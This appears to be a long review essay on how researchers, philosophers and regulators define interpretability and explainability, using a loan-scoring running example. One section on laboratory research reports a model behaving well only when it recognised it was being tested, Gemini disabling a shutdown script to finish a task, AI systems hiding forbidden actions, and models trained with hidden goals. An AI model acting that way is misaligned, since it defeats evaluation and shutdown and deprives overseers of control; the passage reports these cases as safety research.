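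### Six roles around one model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, follow Miller in linking interpretation to the cause of a decision, but say more about the person receiving the explanation. They define interpretability as the extent to which someone gains, and can use, the information a system provides about its decisions and workings. Two people can therefore receive the same explanation and find the system interpretable to different degrees.

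They sort the people around a system into six roles, and one of their examples is a lender:

| Role | What they do | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Build or own the system | The lender or a software company |
| Operators | Enter the inputs and receive the outputs | Staff who deal with customers |
| Executors | Make the decision | Senior staff who set the lending rules |
| Decision-subjects | Live with the decision | Applicants |
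| Data-subjects | Supplied the training data | Past borrowers |
| Examiners | Audit or investigate | Regulators and the financial ombudsman |

One person can have several roles. A loan officer who only passes on a model's result is an operator, while one who may overrule it is also an executor.

The developer of the short loan score and the loan officer who uses it need to know different things. The developer wants to improve the score. She can see that the formula takes off 4 points for each late payment, but she needs the records of past borrowers to find out whether 4 is too many. The loan officer has to enter the right facts and answer the applicant's questions, so she needs definitions that the formula doesn't include, such as whether a payment that arrived two days late counts as late and whether a promotion restarts the count of years in the job.

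The applicant wants to change or challenge the decision, so he needs the two facts the lender recorded about him and the score they produced. He may not be interested in how the lender chose the weights.

An auditor has to consider all applicants. She can work out from the formula that the lender refuses anyone who has been in a job for less than a year, because they score below 5 even with no late payments. To find out whether this rule disproportionately affects women returning to work after having children, she also needs data about applicants. If she is investigating an old complaint, she needs the version of the score that the lender used at the time. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an investigator may want to rerun past decisions with one fact changed, which could take a lot of resources for a model that keeps learning.

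All four people can work out the score by hand, so the model is simulatable for each of them. Publishing the formula would help them all a little, but most of what they still need is not in it: the training data, the meaning of the inputs, the applicant's record and the history of the model.

Past borrowers care about what the lender does with their data. If one of them has her record deleted, a neural network stays the same until the developers retrain it, but a method that decides each application by looking up similar past borrowers may change its answers at once. Tomsett and colleagues think people may want to know this before asking for deletion.

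These interests can conflict. A lender may fear that applicants will game a score they understand too well. If a bank explains a decision by showing a similar borrower's file, it reveals that borrower's personal data. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to decide how much each group learns, and suggest that the roles could help owners and regulators identify these conflicts.

Tomsett and colleagues call their scheme a first draft. They developed it by discussing scenarios and building on earlier papers, and did not test it on people. In a medical scenario, they could not fully agree on whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision. A person's role also leaves out much of what Doshi-Velez and Kim thought important. An accountant and a teenager may both be applicants, but the same explanation is unlikely to suit them equally well.

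### Knowledge about the world

People may also read a model to learn about the world. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, define interpretable machine learning as using models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". The domain is whatever the data describe, so interpreting a loan model should provide knowledge about borrowers and repayment.

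"Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning" (Murdoch et al., 2019) proposes three criteria for judging an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

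The two kinds of accuracy are separate because the network can be wrong about borrowers and the rule can be wrong about the network. Suppose a network correctly predicts whether 90 out of 100 borrowers will repay, and a short rule that researchers extracted from it agrees with the network on 90 of them. If the ten disagreements are all cases where the network was right, the rule is right about only 80 borrowers. If they are all cases where the network was wrong, the rule is right about all 100. A lender who knows both figures therefore still has to check the rule against repayment data to find out how well it describes borrowers.

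Murdoch and colleagues say that developers often have to trade accurate predictions for an accurate description of the model, or the reverse. Simple models are easy to describe correctly but may predict worse when the data are complicated. Complex models may predict better, but post-hoc explanations of them may be wrong. Which loss matters more depends partly on the purpose. Someone checking a model for discrimination needs an accurate description of it, while an engineer may use interpretations only to find inputs that improve the model's predictions. Average accuracy can also mislead, because a model may make most of its errors on one group of people, or may change so much when trained on slightly less data that nobody should interpret its parts.

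An explanation's relevance depends on the audience, but its accuracy does not. In genetics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, but Murdoch and colleagues add that these interpretations should be consistent. By the same reasoning, a bank could tell an applicant about her late payments and tell its developers about the model's weights, but the two explanations should not contradict each other.

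The asthma pattern satisfies both kinds of accuracy, because it was present in the data and Caruana's readable model had learned it. It was relevant to insurers as a fact about death rates and to hospitals as a warning. The definition works less well when a model has learned something false. If a lender's model wrongly treats people from one district as bad borrowers, an auditor needs to know, but she learns a fact about the model, not about borrowers. Murdoch and colleagues count auditing among the uses of interpretation, so their definition is narrower than the practice they describe.

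### Judging research by the decisions it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask what people do with an interpretation once they have it. They want researchers to judge interpretability work by whether it is actionable, meaning that it produces insights about a model that guide decisions outside interpretability research. A decision counts only if people would not have made it without those insights.

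They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify an action, and validation is how much evidence they have that the action works. Suppose researchers find units in a bank's network that respond to an applicant's age. If they write only that this could make lending fairer, their work is low on both dimensions. If they give exact instructions for switching the units off, their work is concrete but not yet validated. It is validated once someone follows the instructions and shows that age no longer affects decisions and that the network does everything else as well as before.

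Orgad and colleagues also want comparisons with simpler methods that require no knowledge of a network's internals. Finding the units would have gained the bank little if it could get the same result by retraining the network without ages. Interpretability methods have often done poorly in such comparisons. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. In 2025 they drew on a workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticized them as insufficiently actionable.

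Some work has met the standard. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues also say the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of language model.

Like Tomsett and colleagues, they expect different people to need different information. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically meaningful features, which she cannot learn from a list of pixels. A policymaker wants a summary of the whole system. They therefore assess understandability separately from faithfulness.

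One objection is that this standard measures usefulness instead of understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system, for example, would improve people's decisions without explaining the model's answers. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that researchers who compare their techniques with simpler methods will keep whatever performs better, whether or not it produced any understanding. Orgad and colleagues themselves report that the computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful.

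Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not expect all research to have an immediate use. They also argue that acting on a finding tests whether it is true, since a finding that reflects only a quirk of the analysis is unlikely to work in practice. One of their criteria is that changing the identified components should have the predicted effect without changing unrelated behaviour. The imaginary highlighting system would fail this criterion because it identifies no components.

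This reply works better for findings that are useful but false than for findings that are true but useless. The account of induction heads became more actionable when Mamba's designers drew on it, but nobody understood the heads any better as a result. Actionability is therefore a reasonable standard for funding research, but it would be a strange definition of interpretability. Orgad and colleagues count any work that aims to explain or analyse a model as interpretability research, and treat whether it is actionable as a separate question.

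### What the laboratories decided

Two leading AI companies have changed their interpretability research in a similar direction. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that they now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

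One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, in the hope that people can understand each feature. The team spent much of 2024 on them and often measured success by how closely a few features could reproduce the original activations. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned in 2017 that a measurement made without people needs evidence that it tracks what people want. The team learned more by trying the features on tasks. It had expected detectors that used them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features did help researchers discover unexpected things, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing, but the team decided that this did not justify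 so much effort.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of success is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team found a pattern in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers could show that the test result was misleading without a complete account of the network.

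Sometimes the team did not need to look inside a model. Google's model Gemini had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that shutting down took priority, it always complied. Nanda and colleagues accept that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and say the name does not matter to them.

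Nanda and colleagues also answer the objection about understanding. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues try to discover it. Nobody can succeed without learning something true about the model, so the task measures both understanding and usefulness. Researchers can also use a proposed explanation to make a prediction and then test it. One reader of the post replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

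Lindsey put less weight on such tests. According to Nanda and colleagues, he found objective tasks useful for checking final results but not very helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. A year later, his team had also moved towards practical work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now gives more attention to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

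One purpose of interpreting a model's activations is to detect misbehaviour that people might miss if they read only its text, since newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is to investigate what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to hide forbidden actions. Both purposes belong to people who can inspect every activation, whom Tomsett and colleagues call creators and examiners. A detector that reads activations could serve them well without giving a loan applicant any explanation.

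Other researchers still hope to understand whole networks. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks are far easier to interpret than he and others had believed, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important advance but does not think it means that interpretability will soon be solved.

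## Interpretability, explainability and understanding

Researchers who work on methods such as LIME may call their subject either interpretability or explainability. Some treat the words as synonyms. Others distinguish them but disagree about the difference, so one author may call a model explainable but not interpretable while another says the opposite. Terminology also varied widely among witnesses to a House of Lords inquiry into AI, which Madsen and colleagues cite and date to 2017. The inquiry noted that many witnesses spoke of transparency, while others spoke of interpretability or explainability, sometimes interchangeably.

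### Where researchers draw the line

Miller, who ties interpretability to the causes of decisions, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) also discuss them together, because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction.

Rudin sharply distinguishes models that people can follow from black boxes that need a second model to explain them. Leblanc (2023) makes a similar distinction in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. He calls a model interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand how it decides by looking at the model alone, and uses "explainability" for methods that present information the model does not show.

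Leblanc argues that interpretability and explainability complement each other, so explanation methods can be useful even when a model is interpretable. A readable formula does not show which past borrowers most influenced its weights, or what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. His example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that produce almost the same regression line although their points form very different patterns. Someone who reads only the line cannot tell which dataset it came from, or whether a straight line was a sensible choice.

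Other authors treat one word as broader than the other. Saeed and Omlin's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) surveyed 58 papers and quoted three incompatible distinctions from them. In one, explainability is the broader concept, covering everything people do to explain a model, while interpretability is a property related to an explanation. Saeed and Omlin then added a distinction of their own, which they concede is not ideal. They define explainability as providing insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience already knows.

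Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, defines interpretability broadly as the problem of understanding the properties of machine learning models, and includes the questions and methods of explainable AI within it. Madsen and colleagues also use the term broadly, for both readable models and post-hoc explanations.

Two papers from 2026 propose new distinctions. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns its scientific content. A model is interpretable if people can understand its inner workings, or at least approximate how its outputs depend on its inputs. It is explainable if they can then connect what they have found to existing knowledge in their field. Interpretability in this sense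 depends mainly on a model's form, so Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. A layer of a network is interpretable but not explainable if a physicist can see what pattern it responds to but can't relate that pattern to anything in physics.

Gambhir and colleagues argue that the opposite combination does not exist, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to what they know. They consider an apparent exception, a network that physicists train to imitate a slow simulation. The network's workings are opaque, but physicists can test it under different conditions and use their knowledge of the original simulation to explain where it is reliable. They argue that such tests already provide some interpretability.

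The other proposal, from Zhong (2026) in *GFGE*, concerns communication. It borrows two terms from research on knowledge management: sense-reading (working out what information means) and sense-giving (conveying a meaning to someone else). Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can gain a meaningful understanding of something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make it understandable. A bank's analyst interprets a model's output when she studies it and explains it when she writes to the applicant, who then has to interpret her letter. Zhong uses both words to describe what people do rather than two kinds of model. Even the short loan score, which anyone can interpret, has to be explained to an applicant who has never seen it.

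The same model can receive opposite verdicts depending on which of these distinctions is used. Suppose a bank uses a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. LIME correctly shows that one refusal depended mostly on the logarithm of the applicant's card spending divided by the average for her postcode. The loan staff cannot connect this with anything they know about borrowers.

| Usage | Is the network interpretable? | Is it explainable? |
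|---|---|---|
| Leblanc | No, because nobody can follow the network itself | Yes, because LIME provides an explanation |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Partly, because LIME approximates how the output depends on the inputs | No, because nobody can relate the result to knowledge about borrowers |
| Saeed and Omlin | Not for the loan staff, because the result makes no sense to them | Yes, if the result meets someone's need, such as a developer's search for faults |
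| Zhong | More for a developer who knows the input than for the staff | Only if someone can turn the result into an account for a particular audience |

Leblanc uses the words here in nearly the opposite way from Gambhir and colleagues, though they would agree on every fact about the network, LIME's report and the staff. Gambhir and colleagues describe their definitions as consistent with common usage in AI, but Leblanc's usage, which follows Rudin's, is also common.

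### Official and legal texts

Standards bodies have not settled the matter either. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the American standards agency NIST, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which an AI system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. This is nearly the reverse of the physicists' usage. Tracing how a network calculates a risk of 0.3 would count as explainability under NIST's definitions and as interpretability under those of Gambhir and colleagues.

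ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The definition does not mention mechanisms, so a language model that correctly named late payments as the main factor in a refusal could satisfy it even if nobody knew how the network had used that information.

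The European Union's AI Act uses both "interpret" and "explanation", but for different people. Under *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organizations that use them, can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), some people affected by a decision can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people are creditworthy, so a bank must be able to interpret its lending system's output, and a refused applicant may be entitled to an explanation.

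Neither article defines interpreting or explaining. Article 86 does not require the bank to trace a network's calculations, but it leaves open whether a plausible paragraph from a language model would be enough if it misdescribed what influenced the output.

The two articles have different starting dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product legislation. It did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so it is unclear whether someone refused a loan in late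 2026 could rely on Article 86. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that a legal right to explanation is arguably a right to justification, because people affected by a decision want to know the reasons that justify it. "You were refused because you made two late payments" explains a refusal, but the applicant may also ask whether two late payments are a good reason to refuse anyone. They add that giving the reasons requires some explanation of the decision, but not a full account of how the model works.

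### Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's argument

People often assume that complex models are more accurate but less explainable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity makes models harder to understand but no less explainable. Their argument relies on how philosophers of science use the word "explanation". An explanation consists of something to be explained, the facts that explain it, and a process that connects the two. They consider four well-known accounts of that connection:

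| Account | What does the explaining | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A law and some observations, from which the event follows logically | A steel ball rolled across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone brought a magnet near it |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law and some facts that make the event more probable | A patient has breast cancer because she carries a mutated gene that raises the risk |
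| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions | Headphones cancel noise because one sound wave interferes with another |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the event | A cell makes a protein because ribosomes, RNA and other molecules each do a particular job |

The first premise is that facts explain an event because of how they are connected to it. None of the four accounts requires anyone to understand or like the explanation.

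The second premise is that making an explanation more complex does not break its connection to the event it explains. An explanation of the rolling ball could add its distance from the magnet, the friction of the table and the full laws of magnetism and motion. It would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow from it logically. In a statistical explanation, extra facts may raise or lower the probability of the event, but the kind of reasoning stays the same. Erasmus and colleagues accept that they must therefore count some bad explanations as explanations. If someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a wizard had put a hex on it, the irrelevant addition makes the explanation worse, but the rest still explains why the salt dissolved.

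The third premise is that neural networks can have explanations of all four kinds. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital that assesses breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers and sorts mammograms into four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977 others. Its classifications matched expert assessments on 77% of the test images, or 87% when the only categories were dense and non-dense. In clinical use, the figures rose to 90% and 94%.

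Suppose the network classifies a particular woman's tissue as dense. A deductive explanation would list the numbers that represent her image, all the network's connections and weights, and the rule that it chooses the most probable category, from which the result follows by arithmetic. A causal explanation would describe how signals passed from layer to layer, and a mechanistic one would describe what the units and layers do. The statistical explanation instead covers why the network agrees with experts so often, by citing how its developers trained it and the images they used.

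The fourth premise is that understanding requires more than an explanation. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes. Some say a person must grasp the explanation, and others say the theory behind it must be intelligible to them. But most agree understanding depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. People's abilities are limited, so they cannot understand a sufficiently complex explanation. A radiologist given every weight in the breast-tissue network would have an explanation of the classification but would still not understand it.

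Erasmus and colleagues conclude that people need interpretation, which they define as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. The radiologist might ask which parts of this woman's mammogram would change the result if they were different. The answer is a new explanation that covers a few features of one image instead of the whole network. A model is interpretable if someone can provide such an interpretation.

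The new explanation must be related to the old one, or understanding it would not help with the original case. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations partly by this relation. An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. An isomorphic one keeps the same structure but puts it in more familiar terms. They also distinguish partial interpretations, which still explain the same fact, from total ones, which change every part of the explanation, including the fact to be explained. Suppose an explanation includes the claim that a variable v affects the classification, and v turns out to stand for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing v with "white tissue" throughout is a total interpretation, because the explanation is now about why white tissue matters.

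A local interpretation explains only some of the cases that the original covered. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 produce 3. One simple way to build such a network is with two units:

u = x, or 0 if that is negative

w = −x, or 0 if that is negative

The output is u + w. If x is −3, then u is 0, w is 3 and the output is 3. If x is positive, w is 0 and the output is x. Someone who only uses positive numbers can therefore replace the explanation with "the network returns the number it receives". This is right for those inputs, but for −3 it gives −3 instead of 3.

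Erasmus and colleagues therefore say that where there is a trade-off with accuracy, it is between accuracy and understanding. A hospital still has the same practical problem, since its doctors wanted to understand the network in the first place, but the problem can now be stated more precisely. If the weights are available, the hospital already has the information from which the classification follows, but it lacks a version its doctors can use.

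The third premise is easier to doubt than the first two. The law about magnets applies to every piece of ferrous metal, but the list of weights describes a single network. Erasmus and colleagues call the list law-like, but a critic could reply that working through it only repeats the network's calculation. Doing so would explain wrong and correct classifications in the same way, so it would not help a radiologist decide whether to believe the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise deny that a complete record of a network's calculations is a good explanation. Erasmus and colleagues can accept that, since they claim only that it is an explanation, not that it is a good one.

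Erasmus and colleagues disagree more directly with Gambhir and colleagues about whether explanation or interpretation comes first. Erasmus and colleagues hold that people can have an explanation of a network before anyone has made it understandable, whereas Gambhir and colleagues hold that people must interpret a model at least partly before they can explain it. If people have only a list of the breast-tissue network's weights, the network is explainable under the first view but not the second.

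### Beisbart and Räz's reply

Beisbart and Räz have two objections to this distinction between the terms. The first is that it seems stipulated. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be strange if every neural network were already explainable. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the terms have no established meanings, and that any precise distinction will conflict with how some people use them. But they also want their account to fit the way researchers talk, and it poorly fits how researchers use "explainable".

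The second objection is that researchers usually want to understand a model and its behaviour, and do not have an explanation to interpret. Erasmus and colleagues describe LIME as a method of local and approximate interpretation, which implies that there is an earlier explanation for it to simplify. But LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a bank can use it on a language model that it rents over the internet. The bank cannot see the model's weights, so it cannot write out the deductive explanation that the philosophers have in mind, even if one exists in principle.

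Beisbart and Räz consider it more natural to treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and to define both in terms of understanding. This avoids having to decide which comes first, but it moves the difficulty to "understanding", which has several meanings of its own. They add that the words matter little, and that philosophers should also look at research that uses neither. For example, some researchers have tried to explain why deep networks predict well on new data by studying how the networks compress information. This work is about understanding neural networks, though the papers do not call them interpretable or explainable.

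### Understanding why and understanding a subject

Many philosophers used to regard understanding as a psychological by-product of having an explanation. Beisbart and Räz report that this view has lost support, partly because philosophers now recognize more than one kind of understanding. Explanatory understanding means understanding why a particular fact holds, and it requires information that explains the fact. Objectual understanding means understanding a whole subject, such as a model, and may not require an explanation.

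An applicant who has seen her path through the deep decision tree understands why the bank refused her, but not the tree itself. A loan officer who has used the same tree for years may know which kinds of applicants it refuses most often, where it tends to make mistakes and how it differs from the model it replaced. He can therefore understand a good deal about the tree without having seen its questions or being able to explain any single refusal.

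Some philosophers think that even understanding why requires an ability as well as knowledge. Henk de Regt holds that understanding requires scientists to be able to recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Similarly, anyone who has studied the short loan score can see at once that one more year in the job will not make up for another late payment. Someone with the full list of weights for the breast-tissue network can calculate any result, given enough time, but without calculating they cannot predict even roughly what will happen if part of the image becomes brighter. This may be why having the list does not feel like understanding, even to a reader who accepts that the list is an explanation.

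Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may be about objectual understanding, because people ask many kinds of questions about models and only some are requests for an explanation. A regulator, for example, might ask what an input means or which groups of people a model treats alike. This view covers more of what researchers study than a definition based on causes alone. It may also require too much in some cases, since an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know why it happened and may not care about the rest of the model. Beisbart and Räz accept that no unified picture may result.

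The philosopher Andrés Páez made a similar proposal in 2019. According to Erasmus and colleagues, he argued that traditional explanations of opaque models are impossible, so researchers should aim for understanding, which people can gain without such explanations. He pointed to simpler models that help people understand how a network functions, and to post-hoc methods that help them understand single decisions. Erasmus and colleagues disagree. They think that traditional explanations of networks are available, and that nobody can understand something without an explanation of it. But they recommend much the same methods as Páez. For example, a hospital could use a simple approximation of its network under either view. Páez would regard the approximation as a route to understanding without a traditional explanation, while Erasmus and colleagues would regard it as a second, clearer explanation.

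Philosophers also disagree about whether people can use a model to understand the world if they do not understand the model itself. De Regt and Dennis Dieks held that scientists can gain understanding only by means that are intelligible to them, which would rule out a black box. Emily Sullivan disagrees. As Beisbart and Räz describe her view, a scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how it does so, because she knows what task it performs. Sullivan thinks the real obstacle is uncertainty about how a model relates to the world. In her example, a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, can improve doctors' understanding of the disease even though they know little about how the network works, as long as they have good evidence that the features it relies on are connected with melanoma. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the researchers could read the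 asthma rule but still needed medical knowledge to see what it reflected.

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz offers a way to keep such projects apart. He classifies types of interpretability by two things: what people want to explain, and what information they use to explain it. The examples from lending are invented:

| What people want to explain | What they use | Example |
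|---|---|---|
| One output | The trained model | An analyst uses a network's gradients to find out why it refused an applicant |
| How outputs depend on inputs | Outputs for new data | A bank submits 1,000 invented applications to a rented model and looks for patterns |
| How outputs depend on inputs | The model and its training procedure | A researcher studies why a network trained on past borrowers also works for new ones |
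| The world | The trained model | An economist uses a lending model to study why people fall behind on loans |

Räz uses this scheme to challenge the common claim that people affected by a model's decisions have no interest in its inner workings. They may not want to understand those workings for their own sake, but an explanation of the decision may still depend on them. Suppose a lender's software counts a late payment twice when a customer has moved house. A refused applicant only wants to know why her score was so low. Experiments with her inputs might show that the late payment had an unusually large effect, but an engineer would have to look inside the software to tell her why.

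The question "Why did the model refuse me?" can have several good answers, and Räz shows how adding a contrast narrows them down. Without a contrast, the answer could include the model's whole history. An applicant who asks why the model refused her instead of approving her wants to know what separates refusals from approvals. She may want to know something more specific, such as which applications similar to hers the model would approve. Miller has suggested that all explanations involve such a contrast, but Räz disagrees. If a model is as simple as the loan score, the bank can fully answer the original question by showing the applicant the formula and her two inputs.

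## Why papers leave the meaning unstated

Lipton complained in 2016, based on his own reading, that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word. Other researchers have since counted definitions in large samples of papers. Their results support him, though the figures depend heavily on what qualifies as a definition.

### How many papers define or test it

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models from six recent meetings of three leading machine learning conferences. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11% claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. At two more specialized conferences in 2025, the share claiming such a definition was 3.6%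 for papers on language and zero for papers on computer vision. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An error rate of about 12% makes little difference to the 77% figure, but it makes the 11% a rough estimate.

The question was also strict, because a clear definition in words would not have counted. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) accepted any definition or measure, even one meant for a single context. It reviewed 106 papers published since 2015 that mentioned "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase. (A feature is an input to a model or a property that the model computes from its inputs.) Only 30 defined the phrase. Of the 49 papers that claimed their own method produced interpretable features, 31 gave no definition.

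Researchers who leave the word undefined can still make their meaning fairly clear by testing a method on people. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) read 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way to explain models. They found user studies in 22% of the papers, and the share stayed at around a fifth throughout. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, so only about one method in 20 was tested on the kind of person it was meant for. In another 33% of the papers, the only evidence was a few examples that looked convincing. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of a more recent sample.

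Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure. They found 18,254 papers by keyword, of which 253 mentioned something like a user test or human evaluation in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, described a study with people. The true share is probably higher, because their search terms included "user test" and "user interview" but not "user study", a very common name for such experiments. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people.

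### Fifteen interviews

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who work on language technology, ten in industry and five at universities, what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean to them. Seven said the words are interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals, and ten described explainability as explaining an output regardless of what happens inside the model. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people called the words interchangeable but also tied interpretability to understanding the model itself. People may use a word loosely even when they have a narrower meaning in mind.

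Two conflicting answers are enough to show that professionals disagree, but 15 interviews are too few to show which usage is more common. Even if seven of 15 randomly chosen people gave the same answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 73%. This sample was not random. Dhaini and colleagues invited 94 people, of whom 14 agreed, and found one more through a referral. They also report that people in industry used the terms more consistently than academics did, but that comparison involves even smaller groups. Most of the 15 wanted shared definitions, but Zhong found no consensus in published work either.

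### Causes with direct evidence

None of these teams asked authors why they left out a definition. But some authors give reasons in their papers, and the history of the field explains part of the confusion.

Some researchers evidently think the meaning is obvious. Suh and colleagues read papers that mentioned human evaluation but did not carry it out. These often stated or implied that their method was "intuitively obvious", for example because its explanations were short or in plain language. Nauta and colleagues likewise found that some authors did not test a model because they considered its design inherently interpretable. But many researchers know that the meaning is unsettled. Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 papers on the field's challenges, and 23 of them called for more formal work, such as agreed definitions and measures. Most of these were literature surveys, so people who invent new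 methods may worry less about this.

Authors can also satisfy a reviewer by citing a standard definition, usually Doshi-Velez and Kim's. This commits them to very little, because the definition requires terms that a human can understand but doesn't specify which human or how anyone would check. Madsen and colleagues adopt this definition and add in the next sentence that researchers do not agree on it. A small count by Suh and colleagues suggests that citing a standard has little effect on what researchers do. Of the 253 papers in their count, 11 cited a 2017 article in which Miller and colleagues had criticized the lack of human testing. Five of those 11 included no human test, roughly the same proportion as among the rest.

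A few researchers explain why they merge the terms. Nauta and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing so that their survey does not miss relevant work that uses a different name. After describing how their interviewees disagreed, Dhaini and colleagues use only "explainability" to keep the rest of their paper simple. These are sensible reasons, since a survey of several hundred papers would exclude many of them if it imposed one narrow meaning. They do not apply to someone who introduces a single method and claims that it is interpretable.

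The best-documented cause is that separate communities developed their own vocabularies. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this happened with "mechanistic", which now has four uses. Specialists in language technology were analysing the insides of networks by 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018 and a section of their main conference from 2020. Many who later took up mechanistic interpretability came from outside that field, often because they feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Popular guides for newcomers began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, and the older group complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing its methods.

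Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input to see what changes. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited it to. He avoided a strict definition of the field and said that it "feels distinct" because of its culture and taste in research.

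People inside such a group can do without a definition because they have learned the word from shared examples, but much of the audience is outside the group and hasn't. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) found that only 37% of the citations to interpretability and analysis papers in its sample of language research came from other papers of that kind. Still, the separate communities better explain why the word has several meanings than why an author doesn't state the intended one.

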